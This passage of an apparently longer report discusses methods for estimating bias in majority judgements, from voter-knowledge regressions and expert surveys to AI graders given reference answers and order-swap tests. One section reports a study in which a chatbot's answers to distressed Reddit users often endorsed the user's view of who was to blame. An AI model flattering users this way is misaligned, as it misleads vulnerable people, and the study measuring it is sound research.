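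It is unclear how much the predictions contributed. Removing the score for accurate predictions eliminated the benefit, but another scoring method that uses no predictions and gives higher rewards for rarer answers also reduced the problem. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) instead has one model predict a second model's answer, with and without seeing a third model's answer. Comparing the two predictions measures how informative the third answer is.

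### From overturned verdicts to an estimate of bias

The surprisingly popular rule gives a verdict on each item, but an evaluator can use it to estimate bias without trusting every verdict. If it is right on average, the bias in the majority's pass rate is

(passes overturned − fails overturned) / number of items.

Suppose there are 700 answers like the convincing one above, of which 400 are right and 300 are wrong. The majority passes all 700. With a large panel of ideal graders, the rule overturns the 300 undeserved passes, so the majority's pass rate is 43 percentage points too high. The average individual grader passes 77% of the answers, which is 20 points too high, so majority voting more than doubles the bias.

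The art experiment shows the same effect with real people. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. Prelec and colleagues explain that most respondents lower their estimates because they know expensive works are rare, so voting counts the same knowledge once for each person. The rule reduced the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%, and comparison with the actual prices showed that this removed the bias.

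With imperfect graders, the direction of the estimated bias can be more reliable than its size. Suppose the rule overturns 90 passes and 20 fails among 1,000 outputs, for an estimated bias of +7 points. If only 80% of the reversals in each direction are right, they account for a bias of 5.6 points. Even if all 20 overturned fails were real mistakes, the majority would still be too lenient on the overturned items as long as more than 20 of the 90 overturned passes were also mistakes. But the rule misses errors that no grader suspects, and those could be biased in the opposite direction.

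The estimate also depends on unbiased predictions. If graders think their colleagues are more lenient than they are, the rule will overturn correct passes and make the majority look lenient. Evaluators can check for this without an answer key. Ideal graders' predictions match the actual votes on average over many items, even though they are off on each individual item. In the example, both averages are 77%. If the average prediction were 85% while graders passed 77%, the evaluator should suspect the predictions before the majority's votes.

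## How voter surveys detect error linked to lack of knowledge

The surprisingly popular rule works only if somebody suspects that the majority is wrong. Political scientists instead look for systematic error among voters by comparing people who know a lot about politics with otherwise similar people who know less. When the two groups' opinions differ, a statistical model can estimate what the public would think if everyone were as well informed as the most knowledgeable people. Researchers call this estimate the public's "enlightened preferences". The information effect is the gap between these and the public's actual preferences.

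The method relies on a view about what people really want. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023), in *As We Like It*, imagine a voter who cares about the environment and must choose between two policies that differ only in their environmental effects. The voter confuses the two and picks the harmful one. After discovering the mistake, the voter would probably deny ever having wanted that policy. The political scientist Scott Althaus, in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), cites Jane Mansbridge's stricter definition of what people want, which includes what they would know after living with the consequences of each choice. No survey can measure that, so researchers use a test of political knowledge instead.

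### From a knowledge test to an estimate

The survey asks factual questions about politics, asks for opinions or votes, and records each person's background, such as age, sex, income and education. The researcher then fits a regression:

P(yᵢ = 1) = F(a + b·kᵢ + c·xᵢ + d·kᵢxᵢ).

Here yᵢ is 1 if person i supports a policy and 0 if not, kᵢ is the person's knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and xᵢ is a background characteristic. Real models include many characteristics, each with its own c and d. F is a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1.

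Next, the researcher sets everyone's knowledge to 1, leaves their backgrounds unchanged, and calculates the probability pᵢ* that each person would support the policy. Then

information effect = average of yᵢ − average of pᵢ*.

A positive effect means that lack of knowledge raises support for the policy.

The term d·kᵢxᵢ is an interaction, which allows knowledge to affect different groups differently. *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, a blog post by Caplan, suggests that knowledge might make rich people more favourable to markets and poor people more favourable to government. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether the country should rely more on markets:

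| Group | People | Well informed | Support among the well informed | Support among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 500 | 250 | 80% | 60% |
| Poor | 500 | 50 | 30% | 50% |

Actual support is 59%. Polling only the 300 well-informed people would give 72%, because most of them are rich. A regression with the interaction predicts 80% support among the rich and 30% among the poor if everyone were well informed, or 55% overall. Lack of knowledge therefore raises support by four points.

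Without the interaction, a linear regression fits one effect of knowledge for everybody. The rich dominate that estimate because they are evenly split between informed and uninformed, which makes them more useful for the comparison. In the fitted model, knowledge raises support by about nine points, and informed support is 66%. Lack of knowledge then seems to lower support by seven points, which is the wrong direction.

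Interactions make the estimate less precise, though. Half of the 55% figure depends on 50 well-informed poor people. The estimated effect is four points, with a standard error of about three, so a survey of this size could not rule out chance.

### Effects on elections and policy opinions

The political scientist Larry Bartels applied the method to the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 in *Uninformed votes* (1996). He tested two reasons why ignorance might not matter. Voters might use shortcuts, such as endorsements, to vote as if they were fully informed, or their errors might cancel out, as the miracle of aggregation requires. He measured knowledge using interviewers' ratings of how well informed each respondent seemed.

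Bartels's results supported neither reason. The average voter's probability of choosing a candidate was about ten percentage points away from the fully informed estimate. *The Irrational Electorate* puts actual choices about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips. Actual election results differed from the fully informed results by an average of three points, so much but not all of the individual error cancelled out. Incumbents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats almost two points better. The evidence of an effect on the overall result was strong in four of the six elections.

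Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, studied policy opinions using more than forty questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The public appeared more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others than it would have if everyone had been equally well informed. Althaus attributes these distortions to the public's modest average knowledge and to differences in knowledge between groups. Such differences matter in the example above, where lack of knowledge changes the rich group's average opinion by 10 points and the poor group's by 18, so a poll represents the informed views of the poor less accurately.

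Researchers disagree about whether the errors have an overall political direction. Caplan describes enlightened preferences as generally more socially liberal and economically conservative than actual opinion, a combination he calls libertarian. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen find no consistent preference for any party or ideology across the studies they review. Those studies found average effects of 2.3 points in six Canadian elections, 2.7 points in six Swedish ones and 3.5 points in three elections to the European Parliament.

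Their own estimate for Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union is much larger. They used a 2017 survey of 2,067 people that included six true-or-false questions, such as whether polling stations close at 10 pm. About a quarter of respondents scored as high as someone who answered all six correctly. They estimated that if everyone had scored that high, the vote to leave would have fallen from 51.9% to 41.3%, reversing the result.

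The method also showed a large effect of knowledge on British opinion about immigration. In a worked example with 34,366 respondents, Ahlstrom-Vij's *Modeling information effects in R with the informationeffects package* estimates that the share wanting less immigration would fall by nearly ten points, from a majority to a minority, if respondents were informed. The standard for "informed" was not demanding, since 46% of the sample answered all four knowledge questions correctly.

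### Party loyalty and the US surveys from 2004 to 2016

Most models of voting include party loyalty because it predicts votes well. Ahlstrom-Vij (2021), in *Do We Live in a "Post-Truth" Era?*, leaves it out of his main analysis because it may be a mediator, an intermediate step through which knowledge affects opinion. Someone who learns where the parties stand may switch parties and then adopt different views. A model that compares only people with the same party loyalty would miss this change. He also argues that including party loyalty is probably unnecessary, since the models already account for race, religion, class and gender, which shape it.

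His study used the American National Election Studies from 2004, 2008, 2012 and 2016 to test whether facts had come to matter less to people's political opinions. If they had, information effects should have shrunk. He measured knowledge with four questions about which party held the House of Representatives and who was Speaker, Vice President and Chief Justice. Only 12% of respondents got the highest score, so he set the threshold for "fully informed" at the 75th percentile.

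He also weighted respondents so that the informed and uninformed groups had similar backgrounds. Well-informed people counted for more if their background made them unlikely to be well informed. In the example of the rich and poor, each well-informed rich person would count twice and each well-informed poor person ten times. The 300 well-informed people would then represent 500 rich and 500 poor people, and their weighted support for markets would be 55%, the same as in the regression with an interaction.

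The effects on support for a Republican president were small. A fully informed public would have given the Republican about 0.2 points more support in 2004, 2.5 more in 2008 and 0.5 more in 2012, but 0.1 less in 2016. The effects on opinions about immigration, gun laws and adoption by same-sex couples shrank over the period, while the trend was less clear for the death penalty and the size of government. Including party loyalty made almost no difference to the policy results and little difference to the referendum result, where the estimated fall in the Leave vote was 9.7 points with party loyalty and 10.6 without.

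Ahlstrom-Vij takes the shrinking effects as evidence that facts had come to matter less to people's opinions. But the share of respondents who counted as fully informed rose from 11% in 2004 to 47% in 2016. When knowledge has only two levels, the size of the information effect is the share of uninformed people multiplied by the average change that information would produce in them. The uninformed share fell from 89% to 53%, so the effect would have shrunk by about 40% even if information had remained just as influential. Only a larger fall would suggest that facts had come to matter less. Ahlstrom-Vij answers a related objection, but his reply covers people who start to use facts they previously ignored, not people who used facts all along and learned more.

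### A comparison with deliberative polling

A regression compares different people, whereas deliberative polling, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, follows the same people as they learn. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them briefing materials, let them discuss the issues and question experts, and then survey them again. Sturgis (2003) applied both methods to the same respondents in *Knowledge and Collective Preferences*.

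The two methods gave broadly similar estimates. In both, political awareness strongly affected individuals' opinions, but many of the changes cancelled out, so overall public opinion usually shifted only modestly. But on a significant minority of issues, the shift was large. An average across all issues would therefore hide the issues where lack of knowledge mattered most.

The agreement between the regression and deliberative polls is good evidence that the regression measures something real. A deliberative poll compares people with their own earlier answers, so permanent differences between informed and uninformed people cannot explain the changes it finds. But participants also hear one another's arguments and read materials chosen by the organisers, which may persuade them for reasons other than accuracy. Neither method checks the informed opinions against a right answer.

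### Comparing the public with experts

Caplan's own research estimates public error by comparing ordinary people with experts. Caplan (2001), in *What Makes People Think like Economists?*, used the 1996 Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy, which put the same 37 questions to 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists with doctorates. Eighteen of the questions asked whether something was a major reason (scored 2), a minor reason (1) or no reason (0) why the economy was not doing better. The average answers to some of them were:

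| Possible reason | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are sending jobs overseas | 1.59 | 0.47 |
| Foreign aid spending is too high | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| Technology is displacing workers | 1.26 | 0.29 |
| There are too many immigrants | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| Education and job training are inadequate | 1.57 | 1.63 |
| People are not saving enough | 1.39 | 1.50 |

The groups also disagreed about why petrol prices had recently risen. Only 27% of the public, compared with 89% of economists, attributed the rise to supply and demand rather than to oil companies seeking higher profits.

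These gaps could have causes other than public error. Economists earn more and have safer jobs than most people, so their answers might reflect their own interests, or they might share a political ideology. Caplan's test can be written as

answerᵢ = a + g·economistᵢ + c·xᵢ,

where economistᵢ is 1 for economists and 0 for everyone else, and xᵢ again stands for background. If self-interest explained the whole gap, g would fall to zero once x included income, job security and similar characteristics. If ideology explained it, adding political views would have the same effect. Caplan treats whatever gap remains as public error.

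A large gap remained, and Caplan (2002), in *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics*, rejected the hypothesis that self-interest was its only cause. Also controlling for ideology and party loyalty, if anything, slightly increased the gap. This may be because the economists in the survey were slightly less conservative than the public on average, and more of them were Democrats than Republicans. Adding education as a control reduced the estimated effect of economic training, but the effect was still large.

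The 2001 paper found a similar pattern within the public. Better-educated people gave answers closer to those of economists, even when Caplan controlled for income, but rich people and conservatives did not generally do so. However, all the economists had postgraduate education and 95% were men, so comparisons with similar members of the public depend on only part of the larger sample.

Caplan later extended the design to beliefs about what politicians can control. In *Systematically Biased Beliefs about Political Influence*, Caplan, Crampton and colleagues surveyed 1,215 members of the public and 673 political scientists who specialised in American politics. They asked 16 questions about how much influence different parts of government had on the economy, schools, crime, the budget and the Iraq war. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 15 questions, and the average difference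 across all 16 was 0.36 on a four-point scale.

The public usually saw more political influence than the experts did. It thought state and local governments had much more influence over the economy, and the Supreme Court much more over crime. But it underestimated the influence of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, on the economy. Controls for self-interest, ideology and education together reduced the gaps by less than 13%.

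The researchers say that they presume the experts are right unless someone gives a good reason to doubt them. In support, they note that 80% of the political scientists answered all four questions on a political knowledge test correctly, compared with 32% of the public. The experts knew more basic facts, but the test did not check whether they were right about, for example, the Supreme Court's influence on crime.

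### Can experts be wrong together?

Two of Caplan's critics, Bennett and Friedman, objected that the economics survey provided no evidence of public error. They argued that he had ruled out only two weak grounds for doubting economists, their wealth and their conservatism, and had ignored the real problem, "which is that economists are human beings." In *Reply to My Critics*, Caplan (2008) agreed that disagreement with experts is not irrefutable proof of error and that human fallibility should moderate confidence in experts. But he asked what would count as evidence of public error if massive disagreement with experts did not. He added that his book sets out the economists' arguments, which readers can judge.

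Caplan is right that the disagreement is evidence, and his controls rule out some reasons why economists might be mistaken. But they can't rule out mistakes that come from economic training itself, because g measures the effect of that training, whether good or bad. If every economics course taught the same false theory, g would include the resulting error, and controlling for income or ideology would not remove it.

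Outside facts can settle some questions without relying on economists, as budget records do for the public's belief about the size of foreign aid.

### Does lack of knowledge change votes?

Other researchers doubt that knowledge has the effects the regressions suggest. Sekhon, in *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, argues that a survey taken at one moment can't show which characteristics came before people's knowledge and which resulted from it. He used panel surveys, which interview the same people several times. He matched people whose level of information changed with people who had given similar answers at the start, including on party loyalty and voting, but whose level of information stayed the same. He then compared how often people in each group changed their vote.

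During the 1980 US presidential campaign, people whose level of information changed between January and June were 11 percentage points more likely than the people they were matched with to have changed their voting intention by September. In a US panel from 1992 to 1996, the difference was 34 points. By November, neither panel showed a significant effect. In 1980, people who learned where Ronald Reagan stood on the issues moved towards him early, and less informed voters followed before the election.

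In Mexico's 2000 election, the effect lasted. Voters who learned during the campaign where the opposition party PAN stood on the political spectrum were 21 percentage points more likely to have changed their vote by election day than similar voters who did not learn this. Much of the movement was away from the PRI, which had governed for decades. Sekhon suggests that polls, interest groups and familiar parties help uninformed Americans vote like informed ones, and that these institutions were weaker in Mexico. He acknowledges that he has no direct evidence for this explanation.

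His US results don't prove that the effect was zero. One estimate, for the period before the 1976 election, was 0.6 points with a standard error of 5.1, which is compatible with anything from about −9 to +11 points. The effects on election results that Bartels estimated fall well within that range. The studies also measure different things, and learning during a campaign may have less influence than a lifetime of following politics.

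Sekhon criticizes Bartels's model more directly. He repeated the analysis for eight elections from 1968 to 1996 and found significant effects in four with the standard method, but none with a method that gives less weight to voters whose choices the model predicts badly. The effects also disappeared with the standard method when he added party loyalty, ideology and their interactions to the model. These additions hide part of the effect of knowledge if knowledge changes people's party and ideology, but if party and ideology influence both what people learn and how they vote, leaving them out creates a false effect. The two possibilities are not easy to distinguish using a single survey.

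Sekhon also questions whether anyone can predict an election in which every voter is fully informed. Candidates and journalists would behave differently in such an election, which would also affect votes. His method addresses the narrower question of what would happen if one voter learned more while everyone else stayed the same.

### What knowledge tests miss

Some critics object that people can vote sensibly without knowing who the Chief Justice is. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen reply that correct answers to such questions are a sign of wider knowledge. People who do well on them also tend to participate more in politics, and interviewers tend to rate these respondents as better informed. Information effects are smaller among groups that other evidence suggests are better informed, such as graduates. Sekhon reports that general measures of knowledge work almost as well as a special set of 27 questions.

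This reply is convincing for general political knowledge but less so for knowledge about a particular decision. None of the six questions in the referendum study was about the European Union. The tests also usually count "don't know" as a wrong answer, so they may partly measure willingness to guess.

A harder problem is that informed people may differ from others in ways the survey doesn't record, such as values or curiosity. Suppose half of the public is curious. Among curious people, 70% are well informed and 60% support a policy, compared with 30% and 40% among everyone else. Knowledge has no effect on support in either group. Support is still 54% among well-informed people and 50% overall, because most well-informed people are curious. A model that omits curiosity would give a false estimate that lack of knowledge lowers support by four points, which is larger than the typical effect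 on elections.

Preferences can also lead to knowledge. Caplan's blog post gives the example of people who know a lot about reptiles and buy more of them. They probably learned about reptiles because they already liked them. He thinks this happens less often in politics, since few people study international trade for fun. Adding values to the model would not necessarily solve the problem, because learning can change people's values as well as their party loyalty.

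### Whether more knowledge means less error

Even a perfect estimate of what knowledge does to opinion would measure bias only under the assumption that knowledge brings people closer to the truth. Let A be the share of people who actually support a policy, I the share who would support it if they had the knowledge in the test, and T the share who would support it if they made no mistakes. Then

A − T = (A − I) + (I − T).

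The left side is the bias, and A − I is the information effect. The remaining term, I − T, is the error that informed people would still make, and the surveys contain no information about it.

If I is closer to T than A is, then the bias has the same direction as the information effect and is more than half as large. For example, if actual support (A) is 60% and informed support (I) is 50%, T must be below 55%, so the bias is more than five points and could be more than ten. The assumption is fairly weak because it requires only that knowledge improve the group's average opinion, not every individual's.

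When informed and uninformed people make the same mistake, the information effect is zero but the bias remains. Sekhon makes this point about his own results, writing that public opinion in established democracies is often mistaken, but that well-informed people share the mistakes.

Knowledge sometimes makes people less accurate. In a 1988 survey cited by Bartels, most strong Democrats said inflation had risen under Reagan, a Republican president, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. In 1996, most Republicans said the budget deficit had grown under Bill Clinton, a Democrat, although it had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion. Bartels notes that such errors are often most common among people who do well on tests of political knowledge, perhaps because following politics teaches them what their own side would like to be true. If knowledge moved the public's average answer away from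 the truth, the enlightened-preference method would show a bias in the wrong direction.

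## Applying the voter-knowledge method to graders of AI outputs

People who grade AI outputs also differ in how much they know about the subject, so a developer can estimate their enlightened preferences with the method used for voters.

### From voters to graders

The knowledge test should cover the subject of the outputs. Raters who compare medical answers could take a short quiz on settled medical facts. The quiz should not reuse the items being graded. If a developer instead measured knowledge by how often a rater's verdicts matched the reference labels, raters who shared a bias with the labels would count as well informed.

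The regression should control for traits that could affect both knowledge and verdicts, such as age, education, first language, occupation and experience with AI systems. It should also control for attention, because a careless rater may both fail the quiz and grade carelessly. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which studied how people and AI models classify texts, compared experts, attentive non-experts and crowd workers. On texts that AI models agreed about, the attentive non-experts agreed with one another nearly as often as the experts did (93%), while the crowd workers agreed much less. Some differences that appear to come from expertise may therefore come from attention.

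Controlling for the time raters spend on each item could hide part of the effect of knowledge, because knowledgeable raters may take longer when they check facts. Controlling for party loyalty can cause the same problem in models of voting.

Voters in an election all face the same choice, but raters usually see different items. If specialists receive the hardest items, the effect of difficulty will look like an effect of knowledge in the regression, so the developer should assign items at random. "Full information" should mean a knowledge score that a fair number of raters from every background have reached, because otherwise the estimate is for kinds of raters who don't appear in the data.

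### A majority that flips

Suppose 1,000 raters choose between answers A and B, and their knowledge is unrelated to their background, so the regression has nothing to adjust.

| Knowledge | Share of raters | Prefer A | Contribution to A's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 70% | 42.0 points |
| Medium | 30% | 55% | 16.5 points |
| High | 10% | 40% | 4.0 points |
| All raters | 100% | 62.5% | 62.5 points |

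Answer A wins with 62.5% of the votes. If everyone voted as the high-knowledge raters do, A would get 40% and lose. The information effect is therefore 22.5 points in A's favour, calculated without anyone marking individual votes as wrong.

The estimate depends on only 100 well-informed raters. Its 95% interval runs from about 30% to just under 50%, so 1,000 raters are barely enough to show that the informed majority prefers B. With 200 raters, only 20 well informed, the interval would run from about 19% to 61%. Few developers collect 1,000 votes on one pair of answers, so they would have to pool many pairs, such as all the comparisons between two AI systems.

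This reading would be false if the well-informed raters differed in some other way the developer didn't measure. Suppose that knowledge has no effect, and that A is chosen by 30% of raters who like brief answers and 75% of everyone else. If 11% of the low-knowledge group, 44% of the medium group and 78% of the high group like brief answers, the table comes out the same. Teaching the less-informed raters more about the subject would then leave A's support at 62.5%.

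It would also be false if knowledge made raters worse. If one answer really is better, everyone should prefer it, so the 60–40 split among the well informed means many of them are wrong too. We can't tell from the votes alone which answer is better. If B is better, 62.5% of all votes are errors, and informing everyone would reduce that to 40%. But if A is better, informing everyone would raise the error rate from 37.5% to 60%.

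### Comparisons of expert and lay graders

No published study appears to have run this full simulation on raters of AI outputs. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*. They took 90 questions from a public advice forum and paired a therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Without mentioning AI, they asked 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists to rate the answers. Both groups generally rated the AI answers higher, including for clarity, supportiveness and overall liking.

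For the public's ratings, the researchers fitted a regression with age, gender, education, other traits and experience of receiving therapy. They let the effect of therapy experience vary between AI models, much as voter studies let the effect of knowledge vary between groups. People with less than a year of therapy were less favourable to ChatGPT's answers than people with none, but for Gemini's answers an interaction of the opposite sign cancelled this difference. Experience of therapy is not a measure of knowledge, however, and the researchers did not predict how everyone would rate the answers if they had more of it. They did not fit a separate regression for the therapists because they judged 23 too few.

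If the therapists count as the informed group, lack of knowledge doesn't explain why the public preferred the AI answers. Both groups could still be making the same mistake. The AI answers were longer and more positive in tone, and Wang and colleagues caution that a poorly rated answer might help a patient more. Despite their ratings, 70% of the therapists said they were extremely unlikely to recommend AI for the kind of advice given in therapy.

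Experts and lay raters differed more when the question was about a specific behaviour. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied when GPT-5.6's answers to people who had posted about their distress on Reddit "endorsed" the user's view, which includes agreeing with the user about who was to blame. Two raters with clinical training coded 60 answers, and 94 lay raters used a simplified version of the criteria to code a larger set that included those 60. A majority of lay raters detected 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had found (60%, 95% interval 42% to 75%).

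Lay raters also reported endorsement in 14% of the cases where both trained raters found none, so they do not necessarily undercount it in total. At these rates, missed cases outnumber false alarms only if the behaviour occurs more than about 26% of the time. AI graders found that each of the three behaviours that Chi and colleagues class as endorsement occurred in 19% to 40% of a larger set of answers. Lay majorities would overcount a behaviour that occurs in 19% of answers by about four percentage points and undercount one that occurs in 40% by about eight.

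The lay raters also found answers written in the style of a friend about as helpful as those written in the style of a therapist, although the friend-style answers endorsed the user's view more often. A developer who collected only helpfulness ratings would not have noticed this difference.

In creative writing, as in the worked example, the majority preference was reversed among experts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers trained in master of fine arts programmes with 516 college-educated general readers. When AI models wrote from instructions and examples in a prompt, the trained readers preferred the human writing, with odds of about eight to one on quality. The general readers preferred the AI writing, choosing it in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model.

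### Near experts and deep experts

Graders who are all called "experts" can differ greatly in how much they know. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared two levels of expertise among people grading long answers to research questions. In the "near-expert" condition, four computer scientists judged answers to existing questions in or near their fields. In the "deep-expert" condition, those four and a fifth expert wrote questions about topics they knew very well, such as their own past research, and judged the answers.

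The AI grader's overall scores agreed with the near experts' preferences on 65.0% of 60 pairs, and with the deep experts' preferences on 57.3% of 75 pairs. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the AI grader can estimate how a general researcher would judge an answer, but not how a specialist would. The evidence for this is weak. The 7.7-point difference has a standard error of about 8 points even if every pair is independent, and the pairs overlap because the experts ranked answers in threes. The questions also differed between the near and deep experts.

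The pattern was different for relevance. When experts marked which paragraphs were off topic, the AI grader's agreement with them was 43.3% in the near-expert condition and 54.7% in the deep-expert condition. When the researchers showed experts some of the AI grader's relevance judgements that conflicted with their own, near experts switched to the AI grader's view more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. A developer who lets near experts see the AI grader's verdict before they choose a label could therefore make the grader look more accurate than it is.

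### Do experts know more or want something else?

The trained readers in the writing study may notice clichés that other readers miss, or their courses may have taught them to dislike a style that most people enjoy. In the second case, a simulation of "informed" readers would replace the public's taste with a profession's. The general readers made no mistake if the question was which text they enjoyed more.

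Experts differ in their standards. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports on nine experts who scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. The researchers gave a small AI model a description of each expert and tried to get it to reproduce that expert's scores. For seven of the nine, the model was less accurate when the description included the expert's stated criteria as well as their professional background. The researchers suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they cannot put into words, and argue that disagreement between experts often reflects legitimate differences in judgement rather than noise.

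Some of it looks like noise. When experts rescored proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, although the rest moved by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are a rough guide at best. The model was also far better at matching scores for technical validity (36%) than for innovativeness (4%). Lin and colleagues note that judging innovativeness requires both outside knowledge and value judgements, so we can't tell from this result which of the two causes the difficulty.

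More knowledge would not settle every dispute between graders. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam answer marked by three examiners, who agreed that its conclusions were correct. The candidate had applied the right section of the law without naming it. One examiner gave the answer 1 point and the others gave it 7 and 8, and the marking rules could be read to support either the low score or the high ones.

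However, values can explain a gap between experts and lay raters only if experts share values that lay raters lack. If experts' standards just varied, some experts would be stricter than lay raters and others more lenient, and the two groups' averages might be the same. Shared values are plausible for the trained readers, who agreed with one another on quality far more than the general readers did (0.41 against 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

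Differences in graders' values affect their grades less when each question asks about only one quality. The experts in Hwang and colleagues' study gave different weights to relevance, coverage and citations when they ranked answers overall, but such weights matter less when the only question is whether a citation supports a claim. Graders can still disagree on narrow questions. Chi and colleagues' two trained raters agreed well about whether an answer soothed the user (0.80) but much less about endorsement (0.40).

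Both groups also have to answer the same question. In Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues' *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), expert graders judged 81% of AI answers about digital abuse by a partner to be inaccurate, incomplete or ineffective. But 114 survivors rated whether they could act on the advice, so subtracting one result from the other would be meaningless. The survivors also had knowledge of their own, and some warned that following the advice could make an abuser escalate. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), the three experts used the same criteria, scale and questions as the crowd workers, so the two groups' ratings can be compared fairly.

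### Giving the same grader more information

Developers can control what an AI grader knows about an item. They can have the same model grade the same outputs with and without a reference answer, the source documents or a search tool, so no difference in background can explain a change in its verdicts. People can take part in similar experiments, but they may remember their first verdict, so the developer would usually have to divide them at random into two groups. A model can start a new session for each condition. The information effect is then simply

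average score without the information − average score with it.

The model's preferences are also the same in both conditions, which answers much of the objection about values. But the experiment cannot detect a preference for long answers if it raises both averages equally, because subtracting one average from the other cancels it out.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of experiment on 435 AI-written proofs of problems from mathematics competitions. Experts had scored each proof from 0 to 7. Six AI graders then scored proofs, and were given a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. Positive numbers in the table mean that a grader was more generous than the experts.

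| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

A developer without the expert scores could still have detected the leniency. Giving o3 both documents lowered its average score by 0.93 points, almost exactly its actual bias. GPT-4o's average fell by 0.79 points, less than a third of its actual bias, because it was still 1.82 points too generous with both documents. The estimated direction of the bias was right for all six graders.

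A reference solution shows how to solve the problem, while a marking scheme also sets out how many points each step earns. The reference solution alone lowered the average scores by 0.1 to 0.7 points, and the marking scheme alone lowered them by 1.2 to 2.2. Much of the improvement may therefore come from adopting the experts' standards rather than from learning mathematics. The experts had used the same marking schemes, and o3's scores moved further from theirs when the researchers gave it different ones. A developer can isolate the effect of knowledge by varying the reference solution while keeping the standards fixed.

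Every grader except o3 showed a smaller bias with the marking scheme alone than with both documents. Without either document, o3 gave higher scores to poor proofs than it did with both, but lower scores to good ones, by 0.8 points on average. If the same experiment used only good proofs, the uninformed grader would therefore appear too strict.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that access to the source material mattered more than the choice of grader. In one example, an AI system had three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house and answered that they did not give the cost. A grader that saw only this answer found no fault with it in three attempts. When the grader also saw the passages, it noticed that one gave a price per square foot.

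Three graders judged whether claims fit their sources on a benchmark where chance is 50%. They scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the sources and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. To separate knowledge from standards, the researchers also ran an experiment that varied four inputs. Providing the source accounted for the whole 32-percentage-point increase in errors found, while stating the requirements did the most to reduce false complaints.

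But extra information can also mislead a grader. For news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article, probably because many different summaries are acceptable. Replacing the article with a plausible but wrong document raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The same weakness appears in legal grading, where *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that an AI grader given a reference solution disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results reached by a different line of reasoning.

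Search tools can supply information when no reference exists. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) took pairs of long factual answers and inserted errors into one answer of each pair, so they knew which was better. GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time with a simple prompt and 81% with a system that checked facts by web search. A more detailed prompt, which asked GPT-4o to write its own answer first, reached 78% without search and 80% with it. The detailed prompt alone improved on the simple one by 15 points, compared with 18 for the search system, so much of that gain did not require new information. Non-expert people chose correctly 77% of the time when they did not call a tie.

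An AI grader's knowledge can also be tested on each item by checking whether it can answer the question itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* that a grader can agree well with people overall and still struggle on the questions it could not answer. Good references helped more than a stronger model did. With better references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with human graders more closely than the much stronger GPT-4o did with AI-written references.

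Uninformed graders tend to err in one direction. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that AI graders without a reference give too much credit to wrong answers, as they did with the proofs. It also warns that graders who rely on references alone can reject a correct answer that the reference omits. If the references are incomplete in this way, giving them to a grader will lower its scores even when its original verdicts were right, and the information effect will make those verdicts look lenient.

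A grader may also fail to accept the information. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that AI graders' scores become unreliable when the reference conflicts with what the model believes. The experiment would then understate the effect of knowledge, especially on the items where the model is most firmly mistaken. A developer can measure this by deliberately altering some references and counting how often the verdicts change to match.

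## Experiments that change something irrelevant to quality

Developers can also test graders by changing something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers. If graders score the same outputs before and after such a change, the true quality of the outputs cancels, and

average score after − average score before = bias after − bias before.

When an experiment changes only something irrelevant to quality, any shift in the average grade comes from bias, regardless of how many graders there are or whether they are people or AI models. This test needs no answer key and can detect a bias that every grader shares.

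### The order-swap test

Suppose graders choose the better answer in 1,000 pairs and see each pair in both orders. If order had no effect, the answer shown first would win about half of the 2,000 verdicts. If it wins 1,160 of them, or 58%, the graders favour the first position by eight percentage points.

Let F be the number of pairs on which the first position won both times, and S the number on which the second position did. Every other pair gave the first position one win, so its total is

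2F + (1,000 − F − S) = 1,000 + F − S = 1,160.

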